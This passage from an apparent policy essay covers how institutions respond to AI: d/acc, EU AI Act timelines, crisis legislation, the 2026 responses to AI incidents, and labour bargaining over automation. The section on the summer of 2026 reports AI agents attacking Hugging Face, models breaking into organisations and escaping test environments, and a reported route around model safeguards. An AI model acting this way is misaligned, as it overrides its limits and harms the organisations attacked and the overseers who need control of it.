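Buterin applied a similar idea to AI in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called his approach "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, and said the "d" could also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, because a society that can protect itself easily has less need of a powerful ruler. He compared this with Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people resist conquest and govern themselves. His examples include encryption, secure computer hardware, air filters and vaccines against new diseases, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

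Some of these pass the test that encryption passed, but proposals to decentralise AI itself do less well.

| Proposal | Does it help somebody who adopts it alone? | Where power could gather again |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model that people run on their own computers | Yes, for private work | With the few companies that can afford to train the next model |
| AI that finds and repairs flaws in software | Yes, if the repairs come before the attacks | With whoever has the strongest model first |
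| An AI delegate that bargains for its user | Only if it can match the other side's | With whoever can spend most on computing |
| An AI network that token holders govern | No | With the largest holders |

An AI model that people run on their own computers is the nearest equivalent to an encrypted laptop, since its maker cannot alter or withdraw it. But a tenant represented by a 2024 model would be at a disadvantage against a landlord with a newer one, whereas a cipher from 2001 still protects messages today. Volunteers could pool their computers to train their own models, much as cryptocurrency miners pool theirs. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs of this kind used roughly a thousandth of the computing power of leading companies' runs, though the volunteers' runs were growing faster.

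Critics of d/acc doubt that anyone can sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones, since an AI that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and terrorists can also download a publicly available model. They also doubt that there is enough time to build defences. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, imagines a superhuman AI that can wipe out humanity. In July 2025 Buterin objected that it assumed enormous advances in attack and far too little progress in defence. The disagreement is largely about whether defenders will get equally capable AI early enough, and the concentration of computing power gives some reason to fear that they will not.

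Gradual disempowerment poses a further difficulty because it doesn't require an attacker. The bookkeeping company's owner would still have replaced her 180 employees even if they had encrypted every message and run excellent AI at home. Better tools might help some of them start businesses, or organise without their employer reading their plans, but would not make her need their work again.

Buterin does not rely on decentralised tools alone. In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, he considered how to respond if superhuman AI arrived within a few years, before defences were ready. He suggested making the users, sellers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that was not enough, he proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI computers would contain a chip that let them run only with new weekly signatures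 from three international bodies, which could not authorise one machine without authorising them all. Governments would have to agree on the scheme and require chip companies to build it in before an emergency.

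## How fast institutions act in ordinary times and in crises

Whether governments could prepare Buterin's emergency brake on computing power in time depends on how long laws take, which varies widely. The European Union took more than five years to go from proposing its AI Act to enforcing the rules on the most capable models. In 1933 the United States Congress passed a law to rescue the banks in one day.

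### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

| Date | Step | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the Act | 0 |
| 9 December 2023 | The European Parliament and the member states agree on a text | 31 |
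| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans begin to apply | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on general-purpose models begin to apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems begin to apply | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties on high-risk systems built into products begin to apply | 87 |

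The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act barely covered general-purpose models. The member states and the Parliament added rules on them during negotiations in 2022 and 2023, by which time ChatGPT had made such models famous. A faster legislature would have passed a law without those rules and then had to amend it.

Legislators chose the delays after August 2024 as grace periods. Developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission adopted the detailed procedure for using these powers only on 20 July 2026, 13 days before they took effect, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

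The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for products. But many of the technical standards that companies needed were unfinished, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments, called the AI Omnibus, that would postpone the duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) says that the EU fast-tracked the amendments so that the new dates would apply before the old deadline of 2 August. The amendments came into force on 27 July.

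The EU took a little over eight months to postpone rules that it had taken 39 months to make. A short amendment is easier to agree on than a whole new law, but the difference still suggests that European institutions can move quickly when a deadline is close and businesses want the change.

### Agencies, nanotechnology and the American states

In the United States, Congress often leaves the details of a law to a federal agency. The agency has to publish a draft rule, collect comments from the public, answer them, clear important rules with the White House and then defend the result in court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, looked at 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it reported that the federal workplace safety agency had needed more than seven years for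 an average safety standard. (Some governments now use AI to speed up such work.)

Rules for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of a few millionths of a millimetre, took even longer. In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering advised regulators to treat chemicals in the form of nanoparticles as new substances, because they can behave differently from the same chemicals in bulk. The EU changed its chemicals law to require specific safety data on them from January 2020, more than 15 years later. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency started with a voluntary scheme in 2008, inviting companies to report the nanoscale materials they made. About 30 did so, and the agency estimated that their reports left out roughly 90 percent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale. It made reporting compulsory in 2017.

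This delay seems to have done less damage than people feared. In 2008 researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice, but nothing like the asbestos disaster has followed so far. Nanotechnology shows that law can be slow more clearly than it shows that slow law does harm, and regulators may have been right to wait for evidence.

American states can move faster than Congress. California took less than two years to get from its first bill on the safety of the largest AI models to a law in force. A state senator introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after many AI companies had opposed it. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and on 29 September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It came into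 force in January 2026.

### Counting the lag in doublings

Engineers often compare the time institutions take to act with the growth of AI's abilities. One measure of that growth is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In 2026 both Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling about every four months.

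The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, 24 months after the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every four months, those 24 months allow six doublings, a 64-fold rise. That is enough to go from a five-minute task to one of 320 minutes, more than five hours. The Omnibus postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, which allows four more doublings, a further 16-fold rise.

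The calculation is correct, but it overstates the gap between AI and the law. Its result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over the same two years, doubling every six months would give a 16-fold rise, while doubling every three months would give a 256-fold rise.

The length of tasks AI can do is also a poor measure of its effect on society. Suppose that tasks under five minutes make up 20 percent of an office's work, and tasks under 320 minutes make up 70 percent. If the length of tasks AI can do rises 64-fold, from five minutes to 320, the share of the office's work it can do rises only 3.5-fold. Adoption then takes further time, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

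Legislators also do not have to rewrite a law at every doubling. A duty to assess and reduce the risks of a model applies to the models of 2026 as well as to those of 2024. The Act also lets the Commission adjust the computing-power threshold that identifies the riskiest models without a new law. Developers could start complying before the first fine. Measured to August 2025, when their duties began, the lag is three doublings, or an eightfold rise.

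But the people who enforce a general rule still have to keep up with AI. They have to judge whether a developer's assessment of a new model is adequate, which gets harder as models improve. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that a panel of 60 independent experts, which had only recently met for the first time, would help with this. If officials learn more slowly than the models improve, they may end up applying a well-drafted law to AI that none of them understand.

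### Three emergencies

When Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933, savers were emptying their accounts and most states had closed or restricted their banks. He closed every bank in the country on 6 March and called Congress into session for 9 March. That day the House debated the Emergency Banking Act for about forty minutes, though few members had seen a copy. The Senate passed it that evening, and Roosevelt signed it the same night. Sound banks began to reopen on 13 March, and within weeks savers had returned much of the cash they had withdrawn.

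The war economy took longer to build but changed far more. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Roosevelt signed a law that gave him wide powers to reorganise the government. By February 1942 the government had stopped civilian car production. American factories made about 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944.

Governments moved at a similar speed in 2020. Congress passed the CARES Act, worth about 2.2 trillion dollars, on 27 March, 16 days after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January, and British and American regulators authorised a vaccine in December. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years to develop. The American government promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses before knowing whether the vaccines would work, so manufacturers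 could build factories while testing them.

In all three cases, much of the preparation came before the crisis. Officials of the outgoing Hoover administration had drafted a good part of the banking law. Roosevelt had called for 50,000 aircraft a year in May 1940, and British and French orders had already paid for new factories. American regulators approved the vaccines under an emergency power Congress had given them in 2004, and researchers had worked on the underlying technology for decades.

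An emergency does not always let institutions act quickly, either. In November 2021 the same workplace safety agency that takes seven years to issue an ordinary standard issued one in about two months, requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested. The Supreme Court blocked the standard in January 2022 because it thought the agency had probably exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

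### Why change comes in bursts

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained this uneven pace in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontology, where it describes species that stay much the same for a very long time and then change quickly.

In their account, presidents and legislatures can deal with only a few matters at a time, so they leave most policy to small groups of committee members, officials and lobbyists who specialise in a subject and usually share a favourable view of it. These groups change policy a little each year and resist larger changes. Opponents can break a group's control by changing how the public sees the subject, or by taking it to another body, such as a court, a state government or a rival committee. Each success attracts more attention and more opponents, so change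 that starts slowly can become very fast.

American nuclear power is one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases. In the 1950s a single congressional committee and a friendly agency governed the industry, and the press was enthusiastic. From the late 1960s critics raised safety and environmental objections before licensing boards, courts, state officials and other committees, and press coverage turned against the industry. Baumgartner and Jones show that the old arrangement had broken down several years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A visible disaster can start a burst of change, but campaigners can sometimes start one without a disaster.

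In later work on public budgets, Jones, Baumgartner and their colleagues found the same pattern. Most programmes' budgets change very little from year to year, but a few change far more than a bell curve would predict. An institution's average speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will act on a given subject. Using the AI Act's 63 months to estimate how long the next AI law will take assumes that the next law will receive about as much attention.

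### What stays after an emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs found that the American government grew in each major crisis of the twentieth century and shrank afterwards, but never back to the size it would have had without the crisis. He called this the ratchet effect. Government stayed larger because people had become used to the new powers, officials and businesses had learned to profit from them, and courts had approved them.

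The banking law of 1933, for example, extended a wartime statute of 1917 to peacetime emergencies, and in April 1933 Roosevelt used that power to make Americans hand most of their gold to the government. They could not freely own gold again until the end of 1974. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the emergency he had declared 40 years earlier had never formally ended.

Higgs was a libertarian and saw the ratchet mainly as a loss of freedom, but some of what it preserved may have protected ordinary people. The number of Americans paying income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million by 1945, and from 1943 employers deducted the tax from their wages. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that a government's need for its people's taxes protects them, the wartime expansion of the income tax gave Americans part of that protection.

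Payments to citizens have been easier to end than government powers over them. In 2021 Congress raised a tax credit for families with children, and the share of children in poverty, on the Census Bureau's broader measure, fell to 5.2 percent. Congress let the increase lapse along with other pandemic aid, and the share rose to 12.4 percent in 2022. An allowance paid to workers in an AI emergency might also end with the emergency, while the government kept any new powers of surveillance or control.

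### Eighteen days in June 2026

The fastest American intervention in AI in 2026 came before the summer's incidents with agents. On 2 June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine advanced models before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use two new models, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026), in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe the letter as the government's most significant intervention in an AI company's operations up to then.

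The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for its customers. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted because Amazon had reported a way around the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. The department eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, 18 days into the affair, after Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for future models.

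An institution that already has the necessary power can thus stop a product about as quickly as a company can release one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately that an export needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never so broadly.

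The government acted quickly, but it published neither the order nor its reasons, so nobody outside could judge whether the danger was real. Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had a separate dispute over military contracts. Just Security adds that without broader safety rules the department may have no tool except private orders to one company at a time.

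### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Governments then faced something closer to an emergency, but several of the measures that followed were not responses to it.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Begun before the attack? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Illinois adopts SB 315 on AI safety | Yes | Yes, with fines |
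| 2 August | The EU can enforce its rules on general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, with fines |
| September | News emerges that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies | Yes, according to Axios | Yes, under existing law |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign an accord at the White House | No | No |
| 4 October | President Trump creates a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials | No | No, it coordinates and reports |
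| October and November | The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | No | Yes, under the AI Act |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law five days before the attack began, after committee hearings in April and May, so it was not a response to that attack. Its sponsors did have earlier incidents in mind, including the use of AI to attack a water utility. According to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, they modelled the law on those of California and New York, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The House passed it unanimously.

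Illinois's frontier AI law requires large developers to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger. The law takes effect in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Its most novel part, a yearly independent audit, starts a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The incidents added urgency in Congress but produced no law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month senators were working on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

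The White House chose a voluntary accord, which the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed on 29 September. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), they promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and let an independent board committee review the results. President Trump called the promise "morally binding", but no law enforces it.

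CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. If they keep to this, the accord will have gone from signature to working standards in four months, much faster than any federal rule. The nanotechnology scheme of 2008 is a reason for caution, since most companies ignored it. The accord has fewer and more prominent members, so their inaction would be easier to notice, but outsiders cannot force them to publish what their auditors find.

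Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the Super Intelligence Force had 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. On the day of the accord, the president also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence.

### The first European enforcement

In Europe the law already existed, so the Commission did not need a new majority. On 24 August, three weeks after the Commission's powers began, its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the autumn it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. By then it was an open legal question whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment,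 according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts some research, and the agents had been undergoing tests.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still had no overall picture. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents had been doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings would begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of yearly sales.

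Five months after the attack, the EU had asked questions under a law that had taken five years to make. Having that law in place allowed a fairly quick response, though the response was much slower than OpenAI's own investigation and depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

### Whether this was a crisis burst

By early December neither Congress nor the EU had passed a new law in response to the incidents. Institutions did little compared with 1933 or 2020, mostly making promises, asking questions and opening investigations. One reason may be that the damage was small, since nobody died and most people noticed no change in their lives. Another is that the president opposed binding rules, whereas Roosevelt had asked for them.

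Baumgartner and Jones would expect more to follow, because attention can build up over several events. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November 2026 congressional elections in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Democrats won both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that members of both parties founded a caucus on AI safety that plans to react quickly when an AI system fails.

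They also describe the kind of resistance the theory predicts. When the incoming Speaker left open the possibility of a special committee on AI, some future chairs of existing committees lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in December on which ideas could become law, or on whether a federal law should override state laws. Because a president of the other party can veto any bill, it won't be clear until 2027 or later whether 2026 began a burst.

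The government acts much faster against a foreign rival, as events in the chip trade show. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. By 16 November the Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in other countries, and a week later it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. The department may have been preparing some of this before the report, but it still did in weeks what normally takes an agency years, partly because export rules do not require the usual period of public comment.

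### A loss without a trigger

The main objection to relying on institutions to act quickly in a crisis is that gradual disempowerment may never cause one. Banks close on a particular day, and agents break into a particular company, but the bookkeeping company's staff leave over several years, and each dismissal looks like ordinary business.

The laws and drafts of 2026 support the objection, because they respond to AI that does something dramatic. The White House accord covers models that gain access to systems they should not reach or that assist with weapons. The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk partly by death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in November. The bill would let a judge halt a model only if it posed a near-term risk of causing more than a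 billion dollars in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's own escape, so a judge could not halt a model for replacing every bookkeeper in the country.

The AI Omnibus treats visible and gradual harm differently. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X, whose AI tool Grok had been used to make sexual images of real people, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts. The Omnibus banned AI systems that produce such images without consent, from 2 December. It also gave employers, schools and courts another 16 months before the high-risk duties apply. These duties, which include letting a human oversee the system, are the parts of the Act most relevant to gradual disempowerment.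 The timing does not prove that the scandal caused the ban, but there was no comparable scandal to build support for human oversight.

Slow harms have still sometimes led institutions to act after a single event drew attention to them. The Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, Ohio, was so polluted that it had caught fire about a dozen times before June 1969. The fire that month was brief and did less damage than one in 1952, but the public had begun to worry about pollution, and Time magazine illustrated its report with a photograph of the 1952 fire. The United States founded its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and passed the Clean Water Act in 1972. Pollution had built up over decades, and a minor fire was enough to prompt action once people were ready to see it as part of a larger problem.

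Job losses may also be such events. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that almost 90% of the decline in routine jobs in the United States since the mid-1980s happened within a year of a recession. If companies replace staff with AI in the same way, the losses would come in visible waves. But people may blame the recession and ask for a stimulus, which would not bring the jobs back.

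Climate change shows that visible crises do not always lead institutions to act effectively. Despite many heatwaves, floods and fires, and a treaty that governments signed in 1992, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990. Crises do little when powerful groups would lose a great deal from the remedy and each country can leave it to the others, and both conditions hold for AI.

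If a trigger does come, it may also lead governments to address the wrong problem. After the summer of 2026 they worried about agents that break out of tests, so a burst of new rules in 2027 would probably require audits and incident reports. These would not directly help the bookkeepers, though auditors with a legal right to enter AI companies could later be asked to measure other things. Data centres might be a better symbol. In November voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them, but limiting where companies may build does not determine who benefits from the results.

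Legislators can also write a trigger into law, as Liu proposed for robots. Since 1970 American states have had to extend unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment passes certain levels. A similar law could raise a tax on AI profits, or start payments to citizens, when workers' share of national output fell below a set level. If that share fell from 60 percent by half a point a year, no single year's drop would make news, but the share would reach a 57 percent threshold after six years. The share also moves up and down for other reasons, so legislators might prefer a five-year average, which would reach 57 percent only after eight years, when the share itself would be 56 percent.

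Parliament would have to pass such a law while nothing dramatic was happening, which is when legislatures are slowest. It is more likely to pass one during a crisis about something else, when it would help to have a draft ready, as Hoover's officials did in 1933.

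## Law, ownership and organising where machines threatened work

A union can negotiate a protection that takes effect under agreed conditions, without waiting for legislation. In October 1960, for example, dockworkers on the American West Coast and their employers agreed on a pay guarantee that would start if new machines left the dockworkers short of work.

### The Pacific docks after 1960

The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), between the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented employers, and the longshoremen's union, let employers use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need. In return, the employers paid 5 million dollars a year for five and a half years into a fund for a wage guarantee and other benefits such as early retirement.

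The guarantee covered only fully registered men, which left out casual labourers and the second class of registered workers. It did not apply if hours fell because trade was poor, and it would shrink if the fund ran short.

Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, reports what happened to the work:

| | 1960 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 23.8 million | 12.0 million |
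| Cargo handled (tons, with dry bulk counted at a fifth) | 19.9 million | 56.5 million |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $3.31 |
| Total labour cost | $98 million | $187 million |

Consumer prices roughly doubled over those years. After inflation, dockworkers who kept their jobs earned over 80 percent more per hour, but total pay to dockworkers fell slightly while they handled nearly three times the cargo. Employers' labour cost per ton therefore fell by about two thirds.

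The dockworkers lost the guarantee just before they needed it. At first, trade grew so quickly that they worked 12 percent more hours in 1966 than in 1960. When the union renewed the agreement that year, it gave up the guarantee and took larger retirement payments, including 13,000 dollars for men of 62 or over with 25 years' service. By 1970 hours had fallen by a quarter.

About 15,000 dockworkers then closed the ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972 to win back a weekly pay guarantee, according to *Wage Chronology*, a US Department of Labor bulletin of 1974. The new guarantee was 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered workers and 18 hours' pay for the second class of workers. But the employers limited their liability to 5.2 million dollars a year. At about 5 dollars an hour, that would have covered the 36-hour guarantee for only about 560 workers who had no work all year.

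Public authorities then weakened the deal. A federal board set up to control inflation cut the first wage rise from 72 cents an hour to 42, and the workers did not get the other 30 cents until 1974. A judge also struck down a tax on containers packed by other workers, which was meant to help fund the guarantee.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025) shows that the guarantee still covers registered workers who lose work because of technology, and that union members maintain and repair the machines. Employers have had complaints too, and in 1999 they wanted the union to return to the "original intent" of the 1960 deal, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Longshore settlement may bring 3 years of labor peace*. By then, containers had eliminated thousands of union jobs, as the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck* recounts, while the remaining members had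 become some of the best-paid workers of their kind.

Harry Bridges, who led the union in 1960, seems to have expected this. According to Capital & Main, a Californian news site, he reportedly said that one longshoreman might some day handle all the cargo in American harbours, but that longshoreman would be a union member and extremely well paid.

### The East Coast ports

About 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, who wanted to keep machines out of the ports, went on strike for three days in October 2024. They returned to work after employers agreed to raise the top hourly wage from 39 to 63 dollars over six years, according to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025). The two sides settled their dispute over automation in January 2025. An unnamed source told Fortune that the deal rules out full automation but lets ports introduce more technology if they also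 hire new workers.

According to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025), nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, which runs until 30 September 2030. The union's president claimed "full protections against automation", but The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025) reports that the union had earlier refused even partial automation. According to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* (2025), the contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports. That is about half the number that Fortune says went on strike.

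These workers kept more jobs than their West Coast colleagues did in 1960, at least on paper. But the port operators' promise covers less than six years, and a terminal can take years to plan and build, so an operator that wants full automation could wait for the contract to end.

### Hollywood's writers and actors

American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The Writers Guild of America's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists what they won. A studio cannot treat AI-generated text as a writer's work, or give a writer an AI script and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. It must tell writers when material comes from AI and cannot make them use AI.

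The Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* confirms that the new four-year contract keeps all these terms. Studios must now also notify the guild in writing if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss payment. Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) notes that the studios did not promise to pay writers for this licensing.

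Neither contract guarantees anyone a job. Television writing jobs fell by 42 percent in the 2023–24 season, from 3,138 to 1,819, according to TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes*. The Writers Guild of America blamed falling cable subscriptions, cuts by streaming services and the studios' delay in settling the strike. Its *Member Updates* (2025) reports that about 37 percent fewer series aired that season. AI does not appear to have caused the fall, but the AI clauses did not help writers whose series no longer existed.

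The shortage of work also affected what the guild could ask for in 2026. Its health plan had lost 122 million dollars in two years, and the guild made rescuing it a priority, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). The studios agreed to contribute 280 million dollars more, and the new AI terms were modest by comparison. Meanwhile, the guild's own employees in Los Angeles had been on strike for two months, and their demands included protection from AI.

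The actors' 2026 contract covers "synthetic performers", characters that AI generates without copying a particular actor. A producer who wants to use one in a role that a person would otherwise play must first bargain with the union, according to Mondaq's *AI Stays At Center Stage At Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026). This gives actors a chance to object or ask for money, but no veto. More than 90 percent of voters approved the contract, though only about 19 percent of members voted, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

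### Who checks that employers keep their word

Unions in other industries mostly ask for advance notice, consultation and human review. The president of the NewsGuild, the largest American journalists' union, said in early 2026 that 57 of its 283 contracts mentioned AI (WTOP News, *Growing more complex by the day*, 2026). One employer, the investigative news organisation ProPublica, objected that it would be a mistake to "freeze editorial decisions" in a contract lasting years. This is the argument that law cannot keep up with AI, applied to contracts. Clauses on notice and consultation largely avoid this problem because they do not depend on what the technology can do.

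Promises to workers about AI are of little use if nobody enforces them. The news company Politico had promised its journalists 60 days' notice, bargaining and human oversight, but introduced two AI products without them. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) recounts that the union complained in August 2024, an arbitrator ruled in its favour in November 2025, and the company then agreed to withdraw both products for good. The union, which represented just over 225 journalists in this case, won completely but waited 15 months for the ruling.

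Unions at Yale University similarly complain that the university broke a promise of 90 days' notice when it introduced an AI system for clerical and library staff, according to Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026). Their contract is due for renewal in January 2027.

Global News' *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards* reports that arbitrators in Ontario rejected a request for advance notice of AI in a dispute covering 14,000 hospital employees. They said so much equipment contained AI that hospitals could hardly comply. After city workers in Oakland, California, voted by 94.1 percent to authorise a strike in October 2026, the city agreed that for three years it would retrain or move workers whose jobs AI threatened instead of dismissing them, according to newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία* (2026).

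Common Dreams' *Bargaining to Save Our Jobs from Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece, argues that unions should bargain over how an employer introduces AI, not only over severance pay afterwards. The Politico case supports this. The journalists could stop the products because their contract gave them a say beforehand. But fewer than 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States belonged to a union in 2024, so most workers would need a law to get the same right.

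### Alaska's dividend

Workers who own part of the machines can earn from them even when nobody needs their labour. Alaska has tried something similar for longer than any other place. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings.

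In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mixture of other states that had resembled it before its dividend began in 1982. They found that the dividend did not reduce the share of people in work, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. The economist Matthew Berman (2018) found that the dividend substantially reduced poverty among Indigenous people in rural Alaska, though this effect had shrunk over time.

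The dividend has been much less secure than the fund. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of its funding, which cut each person's payment from roughly 2,050 dollars to 1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protects the fund's capital but that the legislature and the governor decide each year how much to pay out. The dividend for 2025 was 1,000 dollars, the same as the first one in 1982 but worth less than a third as much after inflation.

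Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980, so when oil revenue fell, the dividend it paid residents was one of the few large sums the state could cut. Alaskans depended for part of their income on a government that could reduce it, which is a small version of the shifted burden that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

AI companies have taken up the idea of public wealth funds. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists national wealth funds with stakes in AI among policies worth studying, and OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public fund that would give every citizen a share of the growth. The scale would be a problem. Alaska's Permanent Fund held about 80 billion dollars in 2025 for some 740,000 people, or around 108,000 dollars each. Matching that across the United States would take about 37 trillion dollars, more than the country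 produces in a year.

If a national fund owned a tenth of AI companies worth 5 trillion dollars and paid out 5 percent of its value each year, each of 340 million Americans would receive about 74 dollars a year. The payment would become significant only if the companies grew to many times that value or the public owned far more of them. A fund created early could buy its shares more cheaply than one created later, provided the companies grew.

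Public ownership does not necessarily give citizens control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Citizens received no payment and no vote on how the company uses its technology.

### Workers on German company boards

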